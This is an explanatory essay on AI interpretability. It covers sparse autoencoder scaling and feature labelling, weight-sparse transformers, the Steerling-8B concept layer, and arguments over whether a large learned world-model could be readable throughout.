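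The error floor may reflect noise in the activations, which no dictionary could compress, or structure that is not a sum of a few directions. A curved structure, or manifold, would cause a particular problem, because adding features would keep reducing the error while only dividing one concept more finely. For example, if a model represents hue as a position on a circle, an autoencoder may use one feature for each colour. Eight evenly spaced directions would leave 5 per cent of the variance unexplained, 16 would leave 1.3 per cent, and 32 would leave about 0.3 per cent.

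*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyses this possibility with a mathematical model in which an autoencoder can represent far fewer concepts than it has features. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) uses manifold structure to predict how autoencoder scaling differs between layers. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) treats the number of different activations in the training data separately from the number of times the autoencoder is trained on them. A falling error is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder is finding more of a model's concepts.

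Larger models are harder to break down into features. Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family and found that the larger ones needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Growing the dictionary also reduced the error more slowly for the larger models. Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely still orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more compute than training Sonnet had.

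### Why laboratories changed course

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders. When the team tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations did better than one that used an autoencoder's features. The team's objection was therefore that the features were not useful enough for a practical task, not that the method failed on large models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, likewise distinguishes whether autoencoders recover features from whether those features are interpretable or useful.

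DeepMind kept working on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its open Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI, including the GPT-4 study's lead author, tried training models whose weights are easier to read. Anthropic's 2026 work on natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens did not use a learned dictionary.

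GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet are now several generations old, and their developers have not published their sizes. The newest model in the readings described earlier is Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic used written descriptions. Researchers can still extract meaningful concepts as models grow, but sparse autoencoders need more resources to reach a given reconstruction quality.

### Labelling millions of features

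A person who spent one minute labeling each of the 12 million working features in Sonnet's largest dictionary would need 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years, and that dictionary covers only one layer of one model. Researchers therefore use language models to write the labels.

In the usual procedure, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, or label. It then uses the label to predict how strongly the feature will respond to other passages, and the label's score is how closely those predictions match the actual responses. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus do this for 100 random features and 100 random neurons from Sonnet. The features scored significantly better on average. This shows that features are easier to describe than single neurons, but not that most of the labels are right.

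A feature's label can have low precision or low recall. Precision is the share of the label's predicted activations that occur, and recall is the share of the feature's activations that the label predicts. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Suppose a text contains "stop" 1,000 times, and 50 of these follow "don't" or "can't". The label "the word stop" has perfect recall, because it covers all 50 activations, but its precision is 5 per cent. An earlier scoring method depended mostly on recall and gave this kind of label a high score. Gao and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, because their features are more specific.

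Measuring precision properly takes a lot of compute, because it means running the labelling model on a great deal of text in which the feature is inactive. Gao and colleagues therefore tested a kind of label that needs less compute, a list of word patterns. For each activation, a program finds the shortest run of text that still triggers the feature, then checks which words in it can be replaced by any other word. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05, which makes them almost useless as a label. In GPT-2 small, features from larger dictionaries with fewer active features were the easiest to describe with these patterns. In GPT-4, however, a large fraction of randomly chosen activations did not fit a single clear meaning.

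Templeton and colleagues checked precision for four features whose meanings seemed straightforward. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each feature, scoring the strong ones as highly consistent with the label and the weak ones as less so. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They had more trouble measuring recall, because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active in every language.

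These tests don't give a single accuracy figure for automated labels. *AxBench* found that ready-made labels were worse than labelled examples for identifying which feature detects a concept. Even features from networks with random weights can get good automated scores.

Some of a model's concepts may have no familiar name. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Researchers recognised only afterwards that it used a Fourier transform, a method based on waves, so an automated labeller that looked for carried digits would have found nothing.

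### How reading errors add up

Labels that are accurate for single steps may not be accurate enough for long computations. If an inspector reads each step of a model's reasoning correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the probability of reading all 20 steps of a chain correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

| Accuracy on each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
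| 90% | 59% | 12% | below 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To read all 20 steps correctly 95 per cent of the time, the inspector would need to be about 99.7 per cent accurate on each step.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If absorption makes a "tennis" feature fail to activate on every racket picture, the errors cluster in chains that contain rackets, and more chains are error-free than if the errors were independent. The same accuracy on single steps could mean that the inspector reads 95 per cent of chains perfectly, if all the errors fall in the other 5 per cent, or none, if every chain contains exactly one error. Researchers would therefore have to test whole chains to find out how reliable a long reading is.

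An inspector can also correct some mistakes. If the inspector reads "ant" at one step but the model answers eight legs, something is wrong, and intervening on that step may show what. These checks help most when the inspector knows what each step should produce.

The largest dictionary discussed here has 34 million features, but its labels were tested only on samples of 100 or fewer. Dictionaries have grown faster than the evidence for their labels. Gao and colleagues' warning about specific features suggests that accurate labelling also gets harder as dictionaries grow. Better labelling models may offset this difficulty, but the scores above don't show by how much.

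### Models with few connections

Researchers can also make the model itself easier to interpret, so that less interpretation work remains after training. According to Sharkey and colleagues, early work of this kind used small and medium-sized models, such as decision trees. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI with almost all weights set to zero, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then connects to only a few others, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units.

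The models learned to predict Python code. To measure how readable they were, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units and connections, called a circuit, that could still do the task well with every other unit frozen at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's units severely damaged performance, so the model depended on them.

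One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. An early layer activates one unit for any opening quotation mark. A second unit is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

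Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages these marks over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. Two in 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, so the model closes just one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then observed it in the complete model. Ordinary models of similar capability made the same mistake.

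These circuits are more readable than most results from sparse autoencoders because every step is visible, and a reader can predict new errors from them. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and they had chosen tasks that looked simple. The main components of the bracket circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task.

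*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually. The same was not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with 70 million parameters.

At a fixed total number of parameters, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Increasing the total while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, because those weights can go in more places, so the trade-off becomes more favourable as models grow. The obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way, but hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a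 model from 2020.

They also tried to explain an ordinary model by training a sparse one alongside it, with learned translations between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark unit in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict the other kind of mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The ordinary model had only four layers, so it is unclear whether this would work on a large one.

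### A concept layer with eight billion parameters

Concept bottleneck models can be read in less detail, but developers have built a much larger one. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with eight billion parameters that can trace its output to named concepts, words in the prompt and training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it. Steerling is a diffusion model that learns by filling in masked words.

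Training a bottleneck requires concept labels, and no one could write them by hand for a trillion words. The company's labelling system, Atlas, extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts, and trained a model to label short passages with those concepts. Steerling's concept module sits between the main transformer and the final layer that scores possible words. Each word's score is an exact sum of contributions. For example, if "Paris" received 3 points from "France", 1 from "capital cities" and 0.5 from a remainder the module does not capture, suppressing "France" would lower its score by exactly 3 points.

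Madsen and colleagues trained diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models, with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. They conclude that the module imposes a small performance penalty that stays fixed as models scale. In their fitted curves, the models with the module improve faster. Each tenfold increase in compute reduced the error by about 15 per cent in both kinds of model with the module, compared with 13 per cent for the left-to-right model without it and 11 per cent for the diffusion model without it. Madsen and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the smallest models, in which a library of 33,000 concepts takes up too large a share of the parameters, so the faster improvement may not continue at larger scales. The results support the claim that the penalty doesn't grow within the range tested, but they don't show that the module makes large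 models better.

The company also used its smaller models to predict how Steerling would perform:

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (lower is better) | 2.61 | 2.72 |
| Share of the prediction that goes through the concept module | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Match between concepts and related words, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.55 |

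All four concept measures that Madsen and colleagues tracked, including how accurately the model identifies concepts, improved with compute among the smaller models. Steerling fell slightly short of the first three predictions in the table and did better than the fourth. But it did much worse than the overlap of 0.62 predicted by the paper's more detailed formula, which accounts for both model size and training data and fits the smaller models better.

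Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison can't show how much the concept module affects performance, because the models also differ in data, design and amount of training. The matched comparisons on smaller models are better evidence of this effect.

All these figures come from the developer, and no one appears to have tested them independently yet. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't affect its decisions. The exact sum partly answers this objection, because each concept's contribution changes the score. But the contribution named "France" may not represent only France, and the module also has unnamed concepts to carry what the labels miss. Independent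 researchers could suppress a concept in many contexts and check whether the output changes as expected from its name.

The developer's evidence suggests that adding a concept layer carries only a small penalty at eight billion parameters, and that this penalty is stable or falling. Weight-sparse transformers are far smaller and less efficient, but they expose every step of a computation, while Steerling's concept layer exposes only the last. The transformer below that layer, which determines that "France" is relevant, is an ordinary dense network.

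## Can a large learned world-model be readable throughout?

Steerling is readable only at its last step. If a model were readable throughout, a person could start from any concept and follow its definition down to the simplest parts. No one has built such a model at scale, so the case for it rests mainly on argument. Thane Ruthenis makes the strongest argument in *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025). A world-model is the part of a system that represents the structure of its environment and predicts how that environment will behave. "Standalone" means it is not part of an agent with its own goals.

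Ruthenis doesn't propose learning by symbolic methods. In his view, these failed because it is hard to search through symbolic structures for the right one, and changes that make the search easier soon turn the structures into neural networks. He wants a process that may learn in any way, as long as it outputs a symbolic world-model. He compares reading the result to studying a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. The argument has five premises:

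1. People can read their own world-models.
2. They can do this because each chunk is simple given the earlier ones.
3. This reflects how the world itself is structured.
4. The shortest description of the world in a language such as Python would show that structure.
5. A process could find this description at a feasible cost.

### Reading one's own mind

Critics of the first premise point out that people can't read much of what they know. If people could read their knowledge of handwriting, they could easily write with the other hand. If they could read their own visual systems, learning to paint would be easier. Native speakers produce grammatical sentences and notice mistakes, but usually need lessons to state the rules.

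Ruthenis accepts that people can't break most concepts down into basic operations, but argues that people can retrieve and reason with everything they consciously know, including the concepts "cat" and "grammar". That knowledge includes all of science and technology, so an equally readable AI world-model would still give people a great deal of new knowledge.

Science may be a biased example, however, because it is a collective effort and accumulates mostly the steps that one person can explain to another. The thinking that produced those steps may have been much less readable. *Limits to Legibility* compares human reasoning to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo's search through possible moves is easy to present as a sequence of board positions. But the most important part of its reasoning is its neural network's judgement of how promising each position is, which is based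 on a huge number of games and is very hard to explain.

The human example therefore supports the weaker premise that a large body of knowledge can be readable when opaque skills support it. For example, people can reason about cats without knowing how they recognise one. One critic guessed, with great uncertainty, that a world-model as readable as a person's own would be about as useful as an ordinary language model four generations older.

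### Simple steps and long chains

People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so Ruthenis argues that they must understand complex things through a series of simple steps. To predict how a war will affect a friend's job, someone might first consider the economy, then the friend's company, then the job, without having to think about any other company. Each step is simple if the person already understands the previous one.

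Readability depends on how often concepts recur as well as on how simple each definition is. Suppose each concept's definition uses four others, and a reader has to go down ten levels. If no concept recurred, the bottom level alone would contain 4¹⁰ concepts, or more than a million. If the concepts at each level came from a shared pool of 200, the reader would need at most 2,000 definitions in total. Reading errors can also build up along a long chain of definitions, even when each one is simple.

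Some things may not divide into simple steps. If a thousand small, unrelated causes affect the price of a house, no intermediate concept summarises them, and an accurate description has to list them all. The second premise holds only if such cases are rare, or at least unimportant.

### The natural abstractions hypothesis

Ruthenis's third premise draws on the natural abstractions hypothesis, which John Wentworth and David Lorell are developing. In this view, the parts of many systems are independent of one another given the system's high-level state, which consists of the information all the parts share. If the world has this structure, different learners should arrive at similar concepts, and an AI's concepts should make sense to people.

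Suppose a machine makes two types of coin in equal numbers. One type lands heads 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. If we don't know which type we have, seeing one flip land heads raises the probability of heads on the next from 0.5 to 0.68. If we already know the type, the first flip doesn't change the probability for the second. The coin's type is a natural high-level concept because it explains everything the flips have in common and we can identify it from almost any separate group of 20 flips.

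Ordinary objects are more difficult. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025), Ruthenis points out that no single atom of a dog shows that it belongs to a dog, but a head, a paw or a string of DNA does. The shared information appears only after someone groups the atoms into parts. Even then, a head might belong to a statue, so the parts all indicate "dog" only if we already know we are looking at an ordinary animal. Whether a concept is natural can therefore depend on which other concepts the learner already has.

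Different learners might also choose different groupings. CLIP's "pool" feature, for example, grouped swimming pools with billiards, which reflects English more than the structure of the world. A commenter on *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4* (2025) says that an agent might exploit high-level patterns that barely resemble human concepts. The world could then have plenty of structure that we couldn't read.

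### What the shortest description would look like

The fourth premise connects structure to compression. Suppose two photographs of a street each take 8 bits to describe, and 5 of those bits record the same lighting. Describing them separately takes 16 bits, while recording the shared lighting only once brings the total to 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 bits. The shorter description also has a separate entry for lighting, which someone could edit to change both pictures. Ruthenis expects compression to separate out shared information in this way at every level, so that no information appears twice.

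A Python program could also contain a neural network, as a few lines of code to run it and a long list of weights. At 16 bits per weight, eight billion weights would take 16 gigabytes. Ruthenis argues that this can't be the shortest description, because the program has to specify every weight separately. If the best concepts were unfamiliar to us, the shortest way to define them would be through a chain of simple definitions starting from ordinary Python. This argument relies on the third premise. If the world doesn't divide neatly into concepts, the list of weights might be shorter.

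Even a description with the right concepts might be hard to read. In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth points out that a maximally compressed object looks like noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. A search for the shortest program would also remove comments and replace "temperature" with "t". Ruthenis expects some of this and thinks practical adjustments can reduce it. A rare concept may also save too little space to justify a definition, even if it matters a great deal to the reader.

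The hierarchy that Ruthenis proposes is also longer than the shortest description. Suppose X and Y are independent random bits, and S is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. X and Y determine S, so a full description takes only 2 bits. But S is a fact about the pair that neither bit reveals alone, and the algorithm in *Part 1* gives each such fact its own variable, which brings the total to 3 bits. The algorithm needs these variables because a concept such as a shape depends on the arrangement of many pixels. Ruthenis calls the extra length an unsolved problem that is either fatal or a small inconvenience, and suggests that S may describe the structure of the system rather than its state.

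In *Part 4*, Ruthenis also argues that we should expect to live in a world with high-level structure because such worlds have shorter descriptions. A commenter objected that if the basic laws of physics are very simple, those laws and the starting conditions generate everything else, so adding chemistry or economics only makes the description longer. Ruthenis agreed that this defeated his original argument and proposed a repair based on precision.

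A simple example shows how the repair might work. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 is doubled at each step, and only the part after the decimal point is kept. An error of 0.001 in the starting number can grow to 0.512 after nine steps. Predicting ten further steps with the same accuracy requires ten more binary digits of the starting number, so a longer history needs a longer description of its starting conditions. Ruthenis suggests that at some point, describing the structures that appear later takes less space than listing the digits. He calls this reasoning raw, and the commenter noted that the digits might follow a simple rule, in which case a short description would be enough to specify them.

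The commenter also mentioned measuring complexity with a limit on memory. This seems more promising, because it is infeasible to answer a question about a company by simulating physics from the beginning of the universe. Storing facts about companies helps a model answer within limited time and memory. But the goal is then no longer the shortest description, and the readable structure depends partly on the chosen limits.

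### Legg's theorem

One objection to combining readability with power relies on a theorem from Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. Legg considers programs that read the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor can learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. The complexity of a sequence or predictor, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Legg proves that if a predictor p can learn every computable sequence of complexity n or less, then

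K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p.

The proof uses a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat gets every digit of 1, 0, 1, 0, … wrong. A program for such a sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to flip each prediction, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Any simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence.

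The theorem applies to predictors that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity, including sequences designed to defeat simpler predictors, but a world-model has to predict only one world. Legg also proves that a predictor for one sequence need not be much more complex than the sequence itself. Some simple predictors can even learn sequences of unlimited complexity. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in only 0s, however complex its beginning.

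The theorem's lower bound is also low. Legg describes a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits, plus a constant, that learns every sequence of complexity n or less. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,020 bits before the constant, which is less than a short paragraph of text.

Ruthenis replies that a complex model doesn't have to be a tangled one. Wikipedia is far too complex to hold in mind, but people can use it by looking up one article at a time. The theorem doesn't settle whether a powerful predictor can be readable, because it allows for one like Wikipedia and also for a completely unreadable one. Legg's own predictor consists of some short instructions and a single number, which is how many programs of up to n bits produce endless sequences. This number takes about n bits to write, can't be shortened much, and has no parts that a person could look up.

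Legg also finds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about prediction algorithms that are more than moderately complex. They might therefore be unable to prove that a world-model predicts well, even if it is readable.

### The cost of the search

Finding a suitable description may be harder than the theorem suggests. No algorithm can find the shortest description of every possible object. Ruthenis replies in the discussion of *Part 1* that he needs to describe only objects with a particular structure, which an algorithm could exploit. But the algorithm he gives there considers every subset of its variables, and then every subset of the resulting collection. Five variables produce a collection of 31, which has over two billion subsets. He acknowledges that this is intractable and that a practical version would need shortcuts.

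Ruthenis also argues that translating the model into a readable language adds only a fixed amount to its length, because any general programming language can run an interpreter for any other. But this doesn't make the program easier to understand, since a neural network is no more readable in Python than in another language.

The algorithm also needs to know which variables belong together. In Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, a "glider" is a small pattern that moves across the grid, so no fixed set of cells makes it up. A system needs many examples of gliders to learn the concept, but it has to recognise gliders in different places to collect those examples. This is the circular chunking problem again. Ruthenis divides it into two parts. One is recognising known concepts in new forms, for which he had ideas but no formal account. The other is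 assembling suitable examples, and he writes in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* (2025) that he had not yet done much work on this.

There is also no limit to what a system could learn. One commenter on the *Research Agenda* argues that someone could study wrinkled shirts forever, and that only an agent that wants something has a reason to study one thing rather than another. Ruthenis replies that people could choose the training data and combine the model's concepts when they need new ones. Another commenter, who works on finding programs automatically from data, objects that the plan would require a revolution in that field, which has used neural methods and hierarchical representations for years. Ruthenis hopes ideas from other fields will make the problem easier, but he chose not to explain his advantage in public.

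### Graphs with vectors at the nodes

In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) proposes that AI systems keep much of their knowledge in quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs. These are graphs with a learned vector at each node. The vectors replace words, and the links between nodes replace grammar. "A greyhound bit a postman" might have nodes for the greyhound, the bite and the postman, with links showing who bit whom. Because each node keeps its own vector, QNRs avoid the crosstalk that can occur when a tensor product adds everything together.

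A person would read a QNR by having a network translate part of the graph into ordinary language. The translation would lose some detail. For example, a vector can describe a face more precisely than a sentence can, so the reader might learn only that the face is narrow and middle-aged. In the worst case that Drexler considers plausible, people could tell little more than that an entry was about stars and not molecules.

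Editing would mean changing a node or link in a shared store outside the networks that use it. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, someone would replace the node at the end of its "city" link, and every system that read the entry would get Rome. Facts stored separately, such as the language spoken around the tower, would need their own corrections or a rule to update them, as in a symbolic database.

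For reasoning, Drexler suggests approximate unification, which combines compatible descriptions into a more specific one. A simple version uses ranges. Suppose two reports might describe the same dog:

| | Weight | Height |
|---|---|---|
| First report | 20–40 kg | 60–75 cm |
| Second report | 30–60 kg | 50–70 cm |
| Description that satisfies both | 30–40 kg | 60–70 cm |
| Description that covers either | 20–60 kg | 50–75 cm |

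If the second report gave a weight of 5 to 10 kg, no weight would fit both reports, so at least one would be wrong or they would describe different dogs. With learned vectors, the match would be a matter of degree, so a rule about dogs might apply strongly to greyhounds and weakly to wolves. The system would then need a threshold for when to use the rule.

To save space, the store could replace vectors with numbered entries from a fixed vocabulary, like the codebooks described earlier. But a vector's meaning depends partly on the networks that read it, so old entries may gradually change in meaning if developers retrain those networks. A commenter pointed out that Drexler's prospectus doesn't discuss this problem.

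### A store of concepts and a small scene

*The Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture* describes an agent that reasons with a small model of its current situation. The Prop-room is a large store of general concepts, ideally arranged in a hierarchy. The Stage contains only what matters in the current scene, in as much detail as the agent's goal requires. Both are hypergraphs, in which one link can join more than two nodes. A separate memory holds maps and particular events.

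The Stage works in three steps:

1. The agent fills the Stage using what it perceives, what it predicted earlier, its current goal and matching concepts from the Prop-room.
2. It uses the values it is sure of to narrow down the uncertain ones, a process called constraint satisfaction.
3. It predicts the next scene, including its own action, and uses this prediction to decide what to do.

Suppose a hungry agent sees an apple tree. The Prop-room supplies the agent's general concept of a tree, and the Stage adds the branches of this particular tree. The general goal of finding food becomes the specific goal of getting an apple. If the apple is 2 metres up and the agent can reach only 1.8 metres, it can rule out picking the apple from the ground but still consider climbing.

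A person could inspect a single scene, including the goal, without reading the whole Prop-room. Designers could also reward the agent early in training for feeding itself, and later cut the link that makes food a goal. The agent would still know about food and could use that knowledge for other purposes.

The Prop-room itself may be harder to read one concept at a time because, according to the proposal, an entry's meaning comes entirely from its connections to other entries. To understand "tree", a reader might have to follow many links, and changing one entry could change the meaning of its neighbours. This resembles the problem with Harnad's dictionary, in which every definition leads to more undefined words. Perception could connect the concepts to the world, but the design will probably use neural networks for that, at least in later versions.

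The architecture belongs to a wider programme on inherently interpretable architectures, which are designed to be readable from the start. Its proponents recommend giving different functions to separate modules and letting people read the computations without another AI to translate them. They also propose a test of understanding. Researchers start with a small, readable system and use its environment, goal and training time to predict what it will learn and how quickly. If the prediction is wrong, they improve the theory before making the system larger. As the system approaches human abilities, they enlarge it in smaller steps.

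This test is useful only if the predictions come from an account of how the system learns. Researchers can often predict a network's error by extending a curve fitted to smaller networks, without knowing anything about the network's concepts. The paper therefore calls for predictions based on theory, such as when a particular ability will appear. Even a correct prediction would not show that the system had learned the ability in the expected way.

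### Where the opaque processing goes

The main objection to such designs is what one critic of Drexler's proposal calls "conservation of computation". Suppose an unconstrained network does something impressive through processing that people don't understand. If a second system can do the same thing but has to store its knowledge in a readable graph, the opaque processing has probably moved into whichever parts the designers left unconstrained. The critic adds that training will keep pushing useful but unreadable information into those parts, and that preventing this becomes harder as training methods improve.

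This objection applies to H-CMR's opaque rule selector and to the dense transformer below Steerling's named concepts. In the Prop-room and Stage architecture, the process that decides what to put on the Stage could create a similar problem. If it left out a predator, the scene might be readable and still not explain why the agent failed to run away.

Drexler replies that where a system stores knowledge depends on how its designers distribute computation, information and learning. He also rejects the assumption that one general agent has to do everything. A cleaning robot doesn't need deep knowledge of quantum physics, so designers could give it only enough capacity for its own work. It could use opaque networks for movement and conversation and consult the shared store for everything else. It could send difficult problems to separate services.

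This answers the objection for narrow tasks, because a small network has little capacity for a second, hidden world-model. It is less convincing for the services that handle difficult problems, since they would need large networks to interpret and combine entries. Those networks could use an entry in ways that its translation doesn't reveal. Researchers could test for this by replacing entries with others that have the same translation. If the system's behaviour changed, the entries would contain information missing from their translations.

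The word "conservation" may also be too strong, because the objection is an inference, not a proven law. Weight-sparse transformers suggest that, at least for simple tasks, designers can make opaque processing readable instead of only moving it elsewhere, though this takes a lot of computation.

### Working parts and untested wholes

| Design | What existed | What was still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
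| Standalone world-model | A theory of how to learn abstractions from suitable variables | Finding those variables, a practical algorithm and a complete model |
| QNRs | Vectors, graphs and large-scale similarity search | A large shared store that systems can read, correct and reason over |
| Prop-room and Stage | Early work on a prototype for simple games | Learning concepts, choosing the right detail and scaling up |

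The entries for Ruthenis's agenda describe its state in September 2025. Drexler notes that QNRs are arguably already in use, because there is no sharp boundary between them and existing combinations of vectors and graphs. By 2021, Alibaba's shopping recommendations already relied on similarity search among about a billion items, each with a vector of 160 numbers. This shows that a large store can be searched quickly, but not that people can read it. Drexler's full report, *QNRs* (2021), proposes building such stores by translating existing text, then refining and combining the results. The Prop-room and Stage architecture's designer didn't strongly expect it to work, and planned to start with hand-built perception or data already in a suitable form.

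Other work on structured world-models has narrower aims. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to construct world-models for planning at two levels. *Discovering Hybrid World Representations with Co-Evolving Foundation Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues) proposes research into how large pretrained models might help discover world-models with several levels, but doesn't test a system.

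In *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction*, GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus (2025) gave a learning agent a description of its environment as items with attributes. They found that the agent explored best with a hierarchical model, which treated items as a level above pixels and changes in their attributes as a level above the agent's basic actions. They supplied the mapping to items and attributes themselves, so the experiment shows what an agent can do with readable units, but not whether it can discover them.
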